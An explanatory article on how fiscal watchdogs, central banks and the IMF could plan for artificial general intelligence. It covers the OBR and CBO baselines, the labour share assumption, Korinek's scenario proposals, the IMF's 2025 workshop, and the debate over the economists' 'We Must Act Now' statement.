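# Scenario planning for AGI in fiscal and monetary institutions

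## Official projections and why advanced AI barely appears in them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can do. In fiscal and monetary institutions, scenario planning for AGI means working out in advance how its arrival would affect the economy, the budget and interest rates. Some scenarios also include robots that do physical work. A related term, transformative AI, means AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whether or not it qualifies as AGI. Several economists want official bodies to plan for these possibilities. Those bodies now mostly publish a single central projection, in which AI plays a small part.

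### Who makes official projections

Fiscal watchdogs project the public finances independently of ministers. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) publishes a ten-year outlook. The UK Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) publishes a five-year forecast with each Budget and a fifty-year projection every two years. Governments also make their own projections, which can be much more optimistic. CBO expects real growth of 1.8 per cent a year through 2036, while the US administration expects 3.0 per cent, according to *The Congressional Budget Office's Updated Projections* from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Central banks usually look two or three years ahead, because they mainly need to know where inflation will be once a change in interest rates has had time to work. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecasts most of the world's economies over about five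 years, and other bodies use its forecasts. The OBR, for example, takes its path for world growth from the IMF.

Large decisions can depend on small differences in these numbers. The UK government has committed to covering day-to-day spending from revenue in 2029-30, and the OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October, is the official test of whether it is on course. The OBR found a margin of £15 billion and put the chance of success at 56 per cent. Since 2010, the median gap between its three-year-ahead borrowing forecasts and the outcome has been £34 billion. In the United States, Kitco's *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026) described an expected productivity boost from AI as central to the administration's demands for lower interest rates. Kevin Warsh, then the nominee to chair the Federal Reserve, had also adopted this argument.

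### How a baseline is built

A baseline projection is an institution's central path for the economy and the budget, usually assuming that current policy continues. The fifty-year baseline in the OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) is the clearest example.

The OBR starts with the national statistics office's population projection, in which the UK population peaks at just under 73 million in the mid-2050s, and estimates how many people of each age will be working or looking for work. It assumes that unemployment stays at just over 4 per cent and the average working week at about 32 hours, and uses these figures to calculate total hours worked. It then projects growth in productivity, or output per hour, from two components. Capital deepening is growth in the equipment, buildings and software available for each hour of work. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the efficiency with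 which the economy combines labour and capital, and new technology affects the projection mainly through TFP. The OBR projects that TFP growth will rise from 0.8 to 1.0 per cent a year over a decade, as the drag from Brexit fades and the effect of AI grows. Capital deepening adds roughly half a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Multiplying total hours by output per hour gives real GDP.

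CBO uses much the same inputs to estimate potential GDP, the most that the economy can sustainably produce. It feeds the labour force, the services of the capital stock and TFP into a growth model of the kind Robert Solow introduced in the 1950s (CBO 2025). CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that potential GDP will grow by 2.1 per cent a year to 2030 and by 1.8 per cent a year after that.

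The OBR's long-run averages show how few free choices the economic side contains. Some sums are slightly off because of rounding.

| OBR fifty-year baseline | Average growth, per cent a year | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 0.0 | Population projection and a model of participation by age |
| Labour productivity | 1.4 | OBR assumption |
| Real GDP | 1.5 | Workforce plus productivity |
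| Prices (GDP deflator) | 2.2 | Long-term averages |
| Average earnings | 3.7 | Productivity plus prices |
| Nominal GDP | 3.7 | Real GDP plus prices |

The OBR bases its tax and spending projections on its projections for the economy. For the long-term projection, it estimates what an average person of each age now pays in tax and receives in services and benefits, then multiplies by the number of people of that age in each future year. On this method, spending other than debt interest rises from 40 per cent of GDP in 2030-31 to 49 per cent in 2075-76, mostly because of health care and pensions, while revenue stays near 41 per cent. The five-year forecast is more detailed. The OBR sends its figures for incomes, spending, inflation and interest rates to government departments, whose officials forecast each tax and benefit and send the results back for scrutiny.

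Debt is the last step. The primary balance is revenue minus spending, leaving out interest on debt. If r is the interest rate on public debt and g the growth rate of the economy, then approximately:

change in debt ratio = (r − g) × debt ratio − primary balance

The OBR assumes that r minus g settles at about half a percentage point. With debt near 100 per cent of GDP, the government would then need a primary surplus of about 0.5 per cent of GDP to stop the ratio from rising.

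Defining "current policy" requires judgement. In its February baseline, CBO (2026) assumes that tax and spending laws generally stay as they are, with a cut-off of 14 January 2026 for legislation and 20 November 2025 for trade policy. Under these assumptions, federal debt rises from 101 per cent of GDP in 2026 to 120 per cent in 2036. The baseline gives legislators a fixed reference for measuring the effects of a bill, and does not predict that Congress will leave laws unchanged for ten years.

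If earnings rise faster than prices, applying the rule literally for fifty years would move more and more people into higher tax brackets, because UK law by default raises personal tax thresholds only in line with prices. The OBR considers that unrealistic, so it raises thresholds and most benefits in line with earnings instead. Each tax and each kind of spending then keeps roughly its share of GDP unless ageing or a firm commitment changes it, and public services grow with the economy, whatever the reason for the growth. This simplification is harmless when GDP grows by 1.5 per cent a year, but if GDP were to double in a decade, it would be a strong claim about how voters and ministers would choose to use the extra money.

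### Forecasts, sensitivity tests, scenarios and stress tests

CBO (2026) aims its economic projections at the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law, and the OBR also treats its central forecast as a midpoint. The OBR does not regard its fifty-year projections as forecasts of what will happen, because debt would grow explosively in most of them, and some government would have to act before that happened.

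In a sensitivity test, the analyst changes one or a few inputs and recalculates the result. The OBR reports that if productivity growth were half a percentage point higher than in its central forecast, annual borrowing could be around £50 billion lower by 2030-31, and if growth were half a point lower, borrowing could be £40 billion higher. In April, CBO (2026) modelled four cases with a worse economy than its baseline, which it calls scenarios, though they are closer to sensitivity tests. Each would add between $166 billion and $379 billion to deficits over 2027 to 2036. Even the largest increase is less than 2 per cent of the $24.4 trillion in total deficits that CBO projects for those years.

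A scenario is a consistent set of assumptions about one possible future, which the analyst works through without claiming that it is the most likely. Keeping the assumptions consistent is laborious. To work out the effects of a higher and longer peak in energy prices, for example, the OBR has to model higher inflation, weaker growth and tighter financial conditions together before it can estimate that borrowing might be £17 billion higher in 2027-28. A stress test uses a severe scenario to check whether a budget, a policy framework or a bank could withstand it. In the most familiar use, supervisors test whether a bank would still have enough capital after a deep recession.

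Official bodies also publish probability ranges around their forecasts, but even the outer bands are unlikely to account for AGI. The OBR bases the bands around its growth forecast on its own past errors, assuming that future errors will resemble them. That record covers a financial crisis and a pandemic, but no technology that could replace most human work. The OBR itself cautions that future uncertainties are likely to differ from past ones.

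### The AI that the baselines do contain

According to AEI, CBO's growth forecast for 2026 to 2036 includes a boost of 0.1 percentage points a year from AI. Over ten years, that makes the economy about 1 per cent larger than it would otherwise be. CBO's February outlook mentions the wider use of generative AI as a reason for faster productivity growth, and in the same sentence sets it against the slow growth of an ageing labour force.

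The OBR's figure is twice as large but still modest. Its October forecast has AI adding 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, when total productivity growth reaches 1.1 per cent. An annex to the OBR's *Forecasting productivity* (2025) had analysed the question, and in July 2026 the OBR described the range of estimates as under 0.2 to 0.8 points a year. Its central figure is therefore near the cautious end, although the two are not exactly comparable. Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025) reported the OBR's view that a lift of 0.8 points could come within ten years, with most of the effect in the second half of that decade, after a five-year forecast ends.

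Scaling down the OBR's sensitivity test in proportion implies that losing the 0.2-point AI boost would add about £16 billion to annual borrowing by 2030-31, roughly the government's margin against its main fiscal rule a year earlier. This is a crude upper estimate, since the boost builds up over several years, but it suggests that the UK's fiscal plans already depend slightly on AI.

Even optimistic official projections describe a familiar kind of economy, with gains far short of a second Industrial Revolution. In the higher-productivity case of the OBR's fifty-year projection, TFP grows at 1.3 per cent a year, roughly the UK average in the decades before the 2008 financial crisis, and GDP is almost 17 per cent above the baseline by 2075-76.

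The forecasters have evidence for their caution. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four Federal Reserve Board staff economists, found a steep rise in data-centre investment and rapid adoption of AI tools, but only small effects so far on jobs and aggregate productivity. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and the recent pickup in US productivity probably had causes that predate generative AI. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, written by Luck for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites growth of 0.07 per cent over the year to early 2026 in US total factor productivity, adjusted for how hard existing staff and machines were worked. British figures show more that might be an AI effect, but they are hard to interpret. Output per worker in information and communication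 grew at an annual rate of 7.6 per cent between late 2024 and mid-2026, up from 1.3 per cent previously, but growth also jumped in hotels and restaurants, where AI can hardly be the reason.

All of this evidence concerns diffusion, the spread of AI through firms and sectors, which lags well behind what the technology can do. As of December 2026, the strongest AI models work as agents that take a goal, plan the steps and carry them out, alone or in large teams. They often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Yet only 30 per cent of UK businesses reported using any AI technology in September 2026, up from 15 per cent two years earlier. Economists who look at capabilities can therefore form very different expectations from those who look at the national accounts, with good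 evidence on both sides.

A small number in a baseline does not mean that the forecasters think AGI is impossible, because an unlikely extreme hardly changes a central forecast. Someone who gave AGI a one-in-ten chance of arriving within the decade could publish almost the same central forecast as someone who gave it no chance.

### The assumption that AGI could break

Raising the AI boost from 0.2 points to 2 points would not turn a baseline into an AGI scenario, because the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, would stay the same. In the OBR's fifty-year baseline, average earnings grow at the rate of productivity plus prices. The total wage bill is average earnings multiplied by the workforce, so it grows at the rate of workforce plus productivity plus prices. Nominal GDP grows at the same rate, so the labour share stays constant however fast productivity grows. In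 the textbook Solow model, labour also receives a fixed fraction of income whatever happens to technology.

In its October forecast, the OBR expects the split of income between wages and profits to shift towards profits over five years. Corporate profits grow by 23.6 per cent in total and nominal GDP by 19.3 per cent, while real wages lag slightly behind productivity. The OBR expects this shift because profits are low by recent standards and firms will rebuild their margins towards more typical levels, not because machines will replace people.

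Assuming a stable split of income between labour and capital is sensible while technology makes workers more productive and employers have to compete for them. AGI could instead replace workers. Output might then rise sharply while competition from machines held wages down, and the extra income would go to the machines' owners. The tax system, at least in the UK, is poorly suited to that shift. The OBR notes that labour income bears the highest effective tax rate (tax paid as a share of the income taxed) of any tax base.

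Suppose, as an invented example, that national income is 100. Workers receive 60 and pay 35 per cent of it in tax, while owners of capital receive 40 and pay 20 per cent. Revenue is 29, and the government spends all of it. If AGI doubles national income to 200 while total wages stay at 60, revenue rises to 49 but falls from 29 to 24.5 per cent of income. Under the convention that public spending keeps its share of GDP, spending doubles to 58 and the government runs a deficit of 4.5 per cent of GDP. If spending grew by half instead, the government would run a surplus. The OBR has begun to examine a shift of income from wages to capital, in a short analysis of AI, the labour share and tax receipts in its July 2026 report, but its baseline keeps the old split.

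## The calls for AGI scenarios and the IMF's 2025 exercise

### Korinek's proposals

In December 2023, the IMF's magazine, *Finance & Development*, published an early call for official bodies to plan for AGI, written by Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek 2023) began with a disagreement among AI researchers. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, had recently suggested that AGI might arrive within 5 to 20 years, while others were sceptical. Korinek connected this disagreement to the question of whether the human brain can learn tasks of unlimited complexity. If it can, workers who lose their jobs to machines will keep moving into harder work, as they have since the Industrial Revolution. If the brain is a computing device with finite capacity, machines will eventually be able to do the hardest tasks people can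 do, and displaced workers will have no harder work to move into. Two centuries of economic history fit either view, because the machines of that period stayed well short of any such limit.

Korinek argued that governments should prepare for several futures because they cannot tell which will arrive, just as investors diversify when they cannot tell which asset will do well. His three scenarios were business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within five. Though he was highly uncertain, he gave each a probability above 10 per cent.

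The analogy is loose, since an investor can own many assets at once but a government has only one tax system. A government can look for policies that work tolerably in every scenario, or build things now that it would use only in some of them. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the cost and the odds. Suppose, for illustration, that a preparation costs £1 billion whatever happens and saves £20 billion if AGI arrives. On average it pays for itself at any probability above 5 per cent, so it would be worthwhile at Korinek's odds but not at a sceptic's 1 per cent. Replacing income tax in advance would cost far more and need much higher odds.

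Korinek wanted policymakers to test how their economic and financial frameworks would perform in each scenario and to reform the ones that would fail. He also wanted them to have teams of experts continually revise the scenarios and their odds. He did not specify which institution should do this or what would count as failure. Bank supervisors, by contrast, set both a minimum level of capital and a path for the economy in their stress tests. Korinek's article included paths for output and wages, from a model he had built with Donghyun Suh, but none for tax revenue, public debt or interest rates, so a budget office would have had to build most of the test itself.

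His request to the US Senate a month earlier was much more detailed. *Preparing the Workforce for an Uncertain AI Future* (Korinek, 2023), a written statement for a forum on 1 November, recommended a commission in which AI experts would write the scenarios and economists would work out the consequences. The commission would examine how each scenario affected jobs and incomes, how well existing benefits would protect people, how to reform those benefits and the tax code, and how to raise enough revenue if labour came to matter less in the economy. The statement also recommended that the Treasury and the Department of Health and Human Services write an operational plan within 12 months. The plan would settle who was eligible for support, how to deliver it through existing systems such as Social Security, how to fund it, and how payments would rise with productivity and automation.

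The statement also gave an example of a policy meant to suit every scenario, a "seed" universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work). It would pay a nominal sum now and grow automatically if AI began to replace workers on a large scale. Korinek opposed a large basic income under present conditions because existing benefits reach the people who need them at a lower cost. He proposed starting with a nominal one mainly because the payment system takes a long time to build. The system could also deliver money in a recession or after a natural disaster, so it would be useful even if AGI never came. The hard part is the formula for automatic growth, which he left to the two departments.

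Neither recommendation gave CBO a role, which is a weakness on the fiscal side. CBO would measure the bill against a baseline in which AGI does not arrive, so a payment that grows only under AGI would probably appear to cost very little. Legislators would need a separate estimate for the AGI case to judge what they were committing to.

Korinek also took the argument to central banks. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a set of slides hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Korinek (2025) asked the audience what their organisations should do now if they knew that AGI was two or three years away.

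### The IMF exercise of December 2025

The IMF tried out the idea on 10 and 11 December 2025 with the Economics of Transformative AI Initiative, a University of Virginia group that Korinek heads. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit concerned with sharing the gains from AI, helped to write the scenarios. According to the programme, the IMF's *Workshop on Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) began with a day of talks by AI specialists and academic economists, which was open to all IMF staff. A closed half-day scenario exercise followed. The organisers wanted to prepare for "out-of-distribution events", meaning events unlike anything in the data forecasters normally learn from.

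The fullest account is *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an IMF Note that Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues published in April 2026. Era Dabla-Norris, a deputy director of the IMF's Fiscal Affairs Department, guided the work. The Note extends a discussion that she and Korinek began in "AI Futures: Planning for Transformative Scenarios before They Hit" (2026), on the blog of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington think tank.

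The body of the Note puts the number of participants at around 50, but an appendix lists about 30 IMF staff and 15 outsiders, which fits better with the six groups of seven or eight people it describes. The outsiders came from the Federal Reserve Board, three American universities, Google DeepMind, and policy organisations such as RAND. No finance ministry or fiscal watchdog appears on the list, and the Federal Reserve is the only central bank.

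Each group worked on one of two scenarios and on some of six subjects: growth, room for fiscal and monetary policy, employment and income distribution, inequality between countries and migration, trade and capital flows, and financial stability. If each subject came up once under each scenario, about 15 people discussed fiscal and monetary policy, in a half-day that also covered their other subjects. In the first round, "Status Quo", the groups assumed governments did nothing new. In the second, "Governments Respond", they discussed policies that governments would probably adopt or should adopt.

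Both scenarios assume that AI reaches the level of human experts within five years, and that by the early 2030s AI and robots can do most cognitive and physical work. The organisers took this timetable from the heads of leading AI companies, knowing that it was much faster than the median economic forecast. The scenarios differ in how quickly firms and countries adopt the technology. The slower one is called "baseline diffusion", although it has little in common with the baseline projections CBO publishes.

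| | Baseline diffusion | Runaway diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Many countries restrict AI and protect existing jobs | Governments impose few limits |
| Services | AI spreads widely, but licensing rules and the cost of human supervision hold it back | AI works in finance, health care and education with very little supervision |
| Industry | Safety and employment rules slow the spread of robots | Robots work in mines, factories and construction, and build more robots |
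| Firms and markets | In 2027 investors begin to doubt the AI labs' projections, and firms that financed data centres with debt run into trouble | A few large AI firms dominate, and some companies have almost no employees |
| Fiscal and monetary authorities | They adopt AI cautiously | They use AI for forecasting, operations and policy decisions |

With policies unchanged, the participants expected output to grow faster in both scenarios, and most of all under runaway diffusion. In both, they also expected AI to displace workers and the owners of capital to take a large share of the gains. Licences, unions and political influence would protect older workers under slower diffusion. Younger people would bear more of the losses, and some workers would stop looking for a job. Advanced economies would benefit most, above all the United States. Poorer countries could lose investment, because robots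 would make it cheaper to move manufacturing back to rich ones.

The participants also discussed how a falling labour share would affect public finances, a problem that official baselines avoid by holding the share constant. They expected income tax revenue to decline as employment and wages fell, even if the people who kept their jobs earned more. Higher corporate taxes would replace only part of the loss, because capital can move abroad and countries compete to attract it. Countries that mainly buy AI services from others would be worst off, presumably because much of the profit would arise outside their tax base.

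Pressure to spend would grow at the same time. Insurance schemes that require a work history protect fewer people when jobs are scarce, and governments would face calls to invest in energy supply, data centres and cyber security. Barhoumi and colleagues warn that tight budgets could restrict the response, particularly under runaway diffusion, where the need would be greatest.

Most of the Note's remedies are familiar. On tax, it favours better ways to capture economic rents (profits above the level needed to attract the investment) and stronger taxation of individuals' income from capital. It advises against simple "robot taxes". On benefits, it favours schemes that do not depend on having a job and can expand quickly, with something like a universal basic income possible in extreme cases. Its main suggestion for central banks, which would find inflation harder to interpret, is to use scenarios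 more.

Barhoumi and colleagues put more weight on administration than on the choice of policy. They describe state capacity as a binding constraint, because a government can only do what its tax authority, benefits system, financial supervisors and statisticians can carry out. Even good schemes can fail because few people claim, the forms are complicated or claimants feel ashamed. This supports the reasoning behind Korinek's seed payment, which is that a treasury with no reliable way of paying everyone cannot acquire one in the middle of a crisis.

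The Note's recommendations to official bodies are tentative. It says that fiscal analysis "could" include scenarios in which the labour share keeps falling, and that the IMF's surveillance, its regular review of its members and the world economy, should consider AI as a shock that may affect countries very differently. It also recommends near-real-time data on AI use, investment and the exposure of jobs, and regular updates of the scenarios as the technology advances.

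Of these, the falling labour share would change official practice most. The OBR, for example, would have to assume that earnings grow more slowly than productivity and prices combined, then recalculate income tax, taxes on profits and spending on benefits. But Barhoumi and colleagues do not suggest how far or how fast the share might fall, or which department should make the regular updates.

### How much weight the exercise can bear

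In half a day of discussion, the exercise could identify the direction of AI's effects but not their size. A finance minister who learns from it that AI will erode labour tax revenue still does not know whether the loss would be 1 or 10 per cent of GDP, or whether growth would make up for it.

The groups also had no scenario with slow AI progress, although speakers the day before had considered slower progress and thought it would still be highly disruptive. The exercise therefore left out the future that official baselines assume, which is also one of the three scenarios Korinek proposed in 2023.

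This omission weakens the Note's main conclusion, that the outcome will depend on the speed of diffusion and on complements to AI, such as skills and energy, as well as on the technology itself. An exercise that holds capability fixed cannot show how much capability matters. The two scenarios also do not isolate the effect of diffusion, since the slower one includes heavier regulation and a loss of investor confidence in 2027. The conclusion may well still be right, and the evidence on diffusion so far is consistent with it.

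Readers cannot easily tell how widely the participants shared any particular view. The closed session ran under the Chatham House Rule, which allows people to repeat what they heard but not to reveal who said it, and the Note contains no votes or counts. A finding could reflect general agreement or the influence of one persuasive person at one table. The Note presents the views of its eleven authors, which are not necessarily those of the IMF, its Executive Board, its management or the institutions that took part, and it does not require anyone at the IMF to change a forecast.

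As a first attempt, the exercise still showed, with few resources, which questions need a model. It is less clear whether the IMF will build one. Six months after the Note, Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, took a fairly conventional view of AI's upside in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva 2026). She wrote that AI could raise global growth by around half a percentage point a year over the next decade. That is well above the boosts that CBO and the OBR assume for their own countries, but after ten years it would make the world economy only about 5 per cent larger than it would otherwise be.

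Georgieva described mainly financial risks. AI companies might disappoint investors, a cyberattack might disrupt payments or trading, or a fall in share prices might spread through an AI industry whose firms have heavy debts and close financial ties to one another. She thought it was too early to predict the toll on employment and saw no apparent effect so far. A bank supervisor should take all of these risks seriously, but none of them requires AI to replace most workers. The IMF's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists the Note under 3 April 2026, and the later items selected there concern growth in Europe, gaps between countries and cyberattacks.

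### "We Must Act Now" and the reaction to it

In July 2026 a much larger group of economists called for preparation. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) listed Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Korinek and Tom Cunningham as the statement's organisers. It had more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates, and within days the number was approaching 2,000, according to Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*.

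Several signatories had held senior posts in the kind of institution that would have to do the planning. Gita Gopinath had been second-in-command at the IMF, and Jason Furman had chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers. The Decoder's *Nobel laureates and AI leaders warn the window to prepare* also listed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. *We are driving in the fog* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic signed too.

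The statement is three short paragraphs long. The signatories argue that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They want economists, policymakers and technology leaders to study the economics of transformative AI and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer it towards complementing people. They propose no particular policy or deadline, and do not mention budgets, interest rates or scenarios. Korinek had earlier been more specific, asking the Senate for a plan from two named departments within a year. Axios attributed the statement's broad support partly to its vagueness.

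By then Korinek was on leave from the University of Virginia and had joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models. At the Anthropic Institute, the company's in-house body for research on AI's effects on society, he led an effort to study how transformative AI could reshape economic activity. His 2023 proposals predate the job, but an AI company has an interest in people believing that AI will soon be very powerful, so there is good reason to examine the assumptions in his later scenarios closely.

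The best-known objection to the statement came from John Cochrane, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, who ridiculed the idea of policymakers steering AI "before they have any idea what they're doing". He expanded on this in *AI*, an episode of the libertarian Cato Institute's podcast. He argued that economists who want regulation should first identify a market failure and show how the regulation would correct it, and that the signatories had done neither. He said farm workers found other jobs after the tractor arrived, as workers had after earlier inventions. US unemployment was about 4 per cent and AI had no visible effect on the figures, so he thought governments could wait and deal with problems if they appeared.

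Most of this is an argument against steering technology, which a government does not do when it tests its tax system against a scenario. Cochrane's doubts about research are more relevant. He thinks economists are bad at predicting the effects of entirely new technologies, and that a large research effort on things nobody can know may be a waste. A stress test does not require a prediction, but someone has to choose the severe case, and a bad choice could lead a government to prepare for the wrong problem.

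In the release, Korinek warned that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Whether it is safe to wait depends on how quickly AI changes the economy and how quickly a government can respond. If AI displaced workers over thirty years, officials could watch the data, pass laws and build new systems as they went along. If it displaced them over five years, and a new tax or payment system took three or four years to introduce, officials would have to start before the evidence was clear.

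Korinek had addressed the historical argument in his statement to the Senate. He wrote that new jobs are new combinations of abilities that people already have, so machines with all of those abilities could do the new jobs too. This is a good answer if AI gains all of those abilities and is cheap enough to use, but the history of the tractor does not show whether either will happen.

Cochrane is closer to the planners on public finances than the argument over the statement suggests. He said on the podcast that counting on AI to rescue the federal budget would be very poor planning, because growth brings in revenue only if it reaches taxable incomes, and Congress could spend any windfall. Ryan Bourne, the host, added that AI might improve medicine enough to lengthen lives, which would raise the cost of benefits for the elderly. A budget office could usefully turn these points into two scenarios,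 one with fast growth and little extra revenue and another with fast growth and longer retirements.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate who signed, took the opposite view on steering, though not in direct reply to Cochrane. Axios quoted him as calling the pursuit of AGI, in effect, an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work, so he considers a change of direction the first priority. Smith (2026), in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this*, noted that Acemoglu had helped to revise the text before signing it. Smith refused to sign, partly because readers might later associate him with policies that the organisers had not yet announced. He also argued that inventors cannot know in advance whether a technology will replace workers or help them. *Why I Didn't Sign the AI Open Letter* also objected to "steer" and included an edited version of the letter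 that kept the first paragraph word for word.

These critics did not deny that AI might become very powerful. Cochrane hopes it will be one of the defining technologies of the age. The critics would have had less to object to in a statement asking official bodies only to analyse that possibility, although Cochrane would probably still have questioned the value of the research.

### Later proposals and exercises

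Some other proposals in 2026 were more specific. PBS's *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence* reported that in June Anthropic suggested how the US government could respond to three levels of economic disruption from AI. The levels were unemployment of 5 per cent, 10 per cent and an unspecified "unprecedented" rate that would call for more permanent support. Unemployment was then 4.3 per cent. Thresholds like these can turn a scenario into a contingency plan, because officials know in advance when to act. However, US unemployment also passes 5 per cent in ordinary recessions, so officials would first have to decide whether AI was the cause.

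In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that month, Rinehart (2026) also recommended scenario planning and better data, after reviewing the evidence on how firms adopt AI and how it affects wages. In a presentation at the Bank of England, Korinek argued that fiscal policy is the best instrument for dealing with labour market disruption, which would leave monetary policy free to concentrate on the economy as a whole. On that view, finance ministries need the scenarios at least as much as central banks do.

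Other organisations have held exercises similar to the IMF's. On 29 and 30 July, the Windfall Trust and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together companies, researchers and campaigners, took 46 leaders through a slow and a fast scenario for 2030. The Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* had said the aim was to give people a concrete future to discuss instead of debating probabilities in the abstract. Its *Planning for More Than One Future* later reported that many participants doubted the solutions they had discussed would be enough in the fast scenario. Some also opposed a government stake in leading AI companies, which was one of the ideas for sharing the gains. At RAND, Sytsma's *Infinite Potential* (2026) drew on 26 games in which players had to manage a severe economic disruption caused by AI.

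None of these discussions gives forecasters a numerical path for the economy. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), published in September by the Anthropic Institute, provides one for the United States to 2030 in each of three scenarios, including the modest change that the IMF exercise left out. In the most extreme scenario, growth reaches 15 per cent a year and the labour share falls from 60 to 45 per cent. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios, whereas Korinek had offered rough ones in 2023. Its model produces figures for output, wages and unemployment, so a budget office would have to add its own for tax, spending and debt.

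The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has written scenarios for the whole of government. *AI Scenarios 2030*, produced with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, updates an earlier set. GO-Science wants all departments to use the scenarios as a common starting point when they develop and stress-test policy, and its foresight team has offered to help. This is close to the standing expert team that Korinek had in mind, but a department that accepts the help still has to work out how each scenario would affect its own budget.

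## Choosing the scenarios and tracking which one is unfolding

An institution that wants to plan for AGI can borrow a published set of scenarios or write its own. Either way, someone has to make assumptions about how capable AI becomes and when, whether robots come with it, how fast it spreads and what governments do about it. Someone also has to choose how far ahead to look, how many futures to compare and whether to assign them probabilities, and all of these choices limit what the institution can learn.

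### What AI can do, and by when

In both of the AGI scenarios Korinek wrote in December 2023, AI becomes able to do all human work tasks. This happens gradually over 20 years in one scenario, to the end of 2043, and within five years in the other, by the end of 2028. In his business-as-usual scenario, AI automates a range of cognitive tasks, but the workers it displaces move into new jobs that are, on average, more productive than their old ones.

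*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030, and uses them in a survey of economists and other groups. Using a fixed date suits a budget office, whose forecast ends in a set year. The scenarios consist mostly of specific feats, and officials can check whether AI has achieved those more easily than they can check whether AGI has arrived.

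| By the end of 2030 | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | "a capable assisting technology for humans" | "an effective collaborator across domains" | AI systems "surpass humans in most cognitive and physical tasks" |
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in, for example, solar cells | AI does years of research in months or even days |
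| Software | Half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | Almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Better than every freelance software engineer |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing | Books of Pulitzer Prize quality, and AI negotiates the contract |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people; taxis drive themselves anywhere a person could | Help in any home or factory in the world |

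A task counts only if an AI system can do it about as cheaply and reliably as people do now, because a system that could do every job but cost ten times as much as a worker's wage would displace hardly anyone.

Scenarios of this kind age quickly. In the slow scenario, AI still rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems in 2030. AI agents' work in software and mathematics has already made that scenario nearly out of date on software and research, four years early, though it may still be a fair guess for robots.

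Scenarios in which AGI arrives early test institutions harder, and Barhoumi and colleagues report that parts of the technology industry now regard 8 to 10 years as a conservative estimate. A later date is also worth planning for, because a government with 20 years' notice would want to know which reforms to start first.

### Robots, diffusion and policy

If a scenario leaves robots out, displaced office workers can still move into physical jobs. A model by Kording and Marinescu, described at the IMF workshop, separates work that can be done on a screen from work that needs someone on site. In Barhoumi and colleagues' summary, wages may rise at first as AI makes the economy more productive, but they fall later if displaced workers crowd into physical jobs where the stock of equipment is fixed. Capable robots would leave these workers with far fewer physical jobs to move into.

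The two IMF scenarios and the survey's rapid scenario all combine strong cognitive AI with capable robots. Some of the survey's respondents did not accept this combination. Karger and colleagues report that these respondents usually assumed faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics. That outcome seems likely enough to deserve its own scenario.

There are serious arguments for both slow and fast diffusion. Economists surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers were in wide use for decades before productivity responded. But the price of using some frontier models has dropped by more than 99 per cent, and an AI system that can take over a whole job might require less reorganisation of the firm than a new kind of machine. The IMF pair covers both paths. Karger and colleagues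 told respondents that the survey's scenarios described capability, not adoption, so each respondent had to assume a diffusion path, usually without stating it.

It is best to leave policy unchanged in the first run and add policy responses in a second, as the IMF groups did. A response can move the economy as much as AI does, and an analyst who models both at once cannot separate their effects. In the survey, for example, the median economist thought that a universal basic income of $1,000 a month, funded by a 15 per cent value-added tax, would lower US labour force participation (the share of people aged 16 and over who are working or looking for work) by 2 percentage points by 2030. The same economists' forecast for 2030 under rapid AI progress differs from their overall forecast by about as much. Over 20 years, however, unchanged policy is an odd assumption, because any government would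 respond if much of its tax base disappeared.

### Horizon, number and odds

The IMF looked five years ahead, and Karger and colleagues asked about both 2030 and 2050. A ten-year window, the usual one for US budgets, could miss a collapse in wages. In the projections that Korinek published with his three scenarios, wages rise at first in all three and plummet only as the economy nears AGI. If AGI arrived in 2043, a budget window ending in 2036 might therefore include the rise in wages but not the collapse. An office could avoid this by running the calculation through to the year of AGI, even if its published tables stopped earlier.

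Using two scenarios takes the least work and makes the contrast between them clear. The Partnership on AI used a slow and a fast future for 2030 to look for actions worth starting now in either case. Participants in its US discussions generally gave priority to training in both futures. Those discussing global effects mostly saw training as a remedy for the slow future and leaned towards public investment and social protection in the fast one. However, two scenarios leave out futures that differ in other ways.

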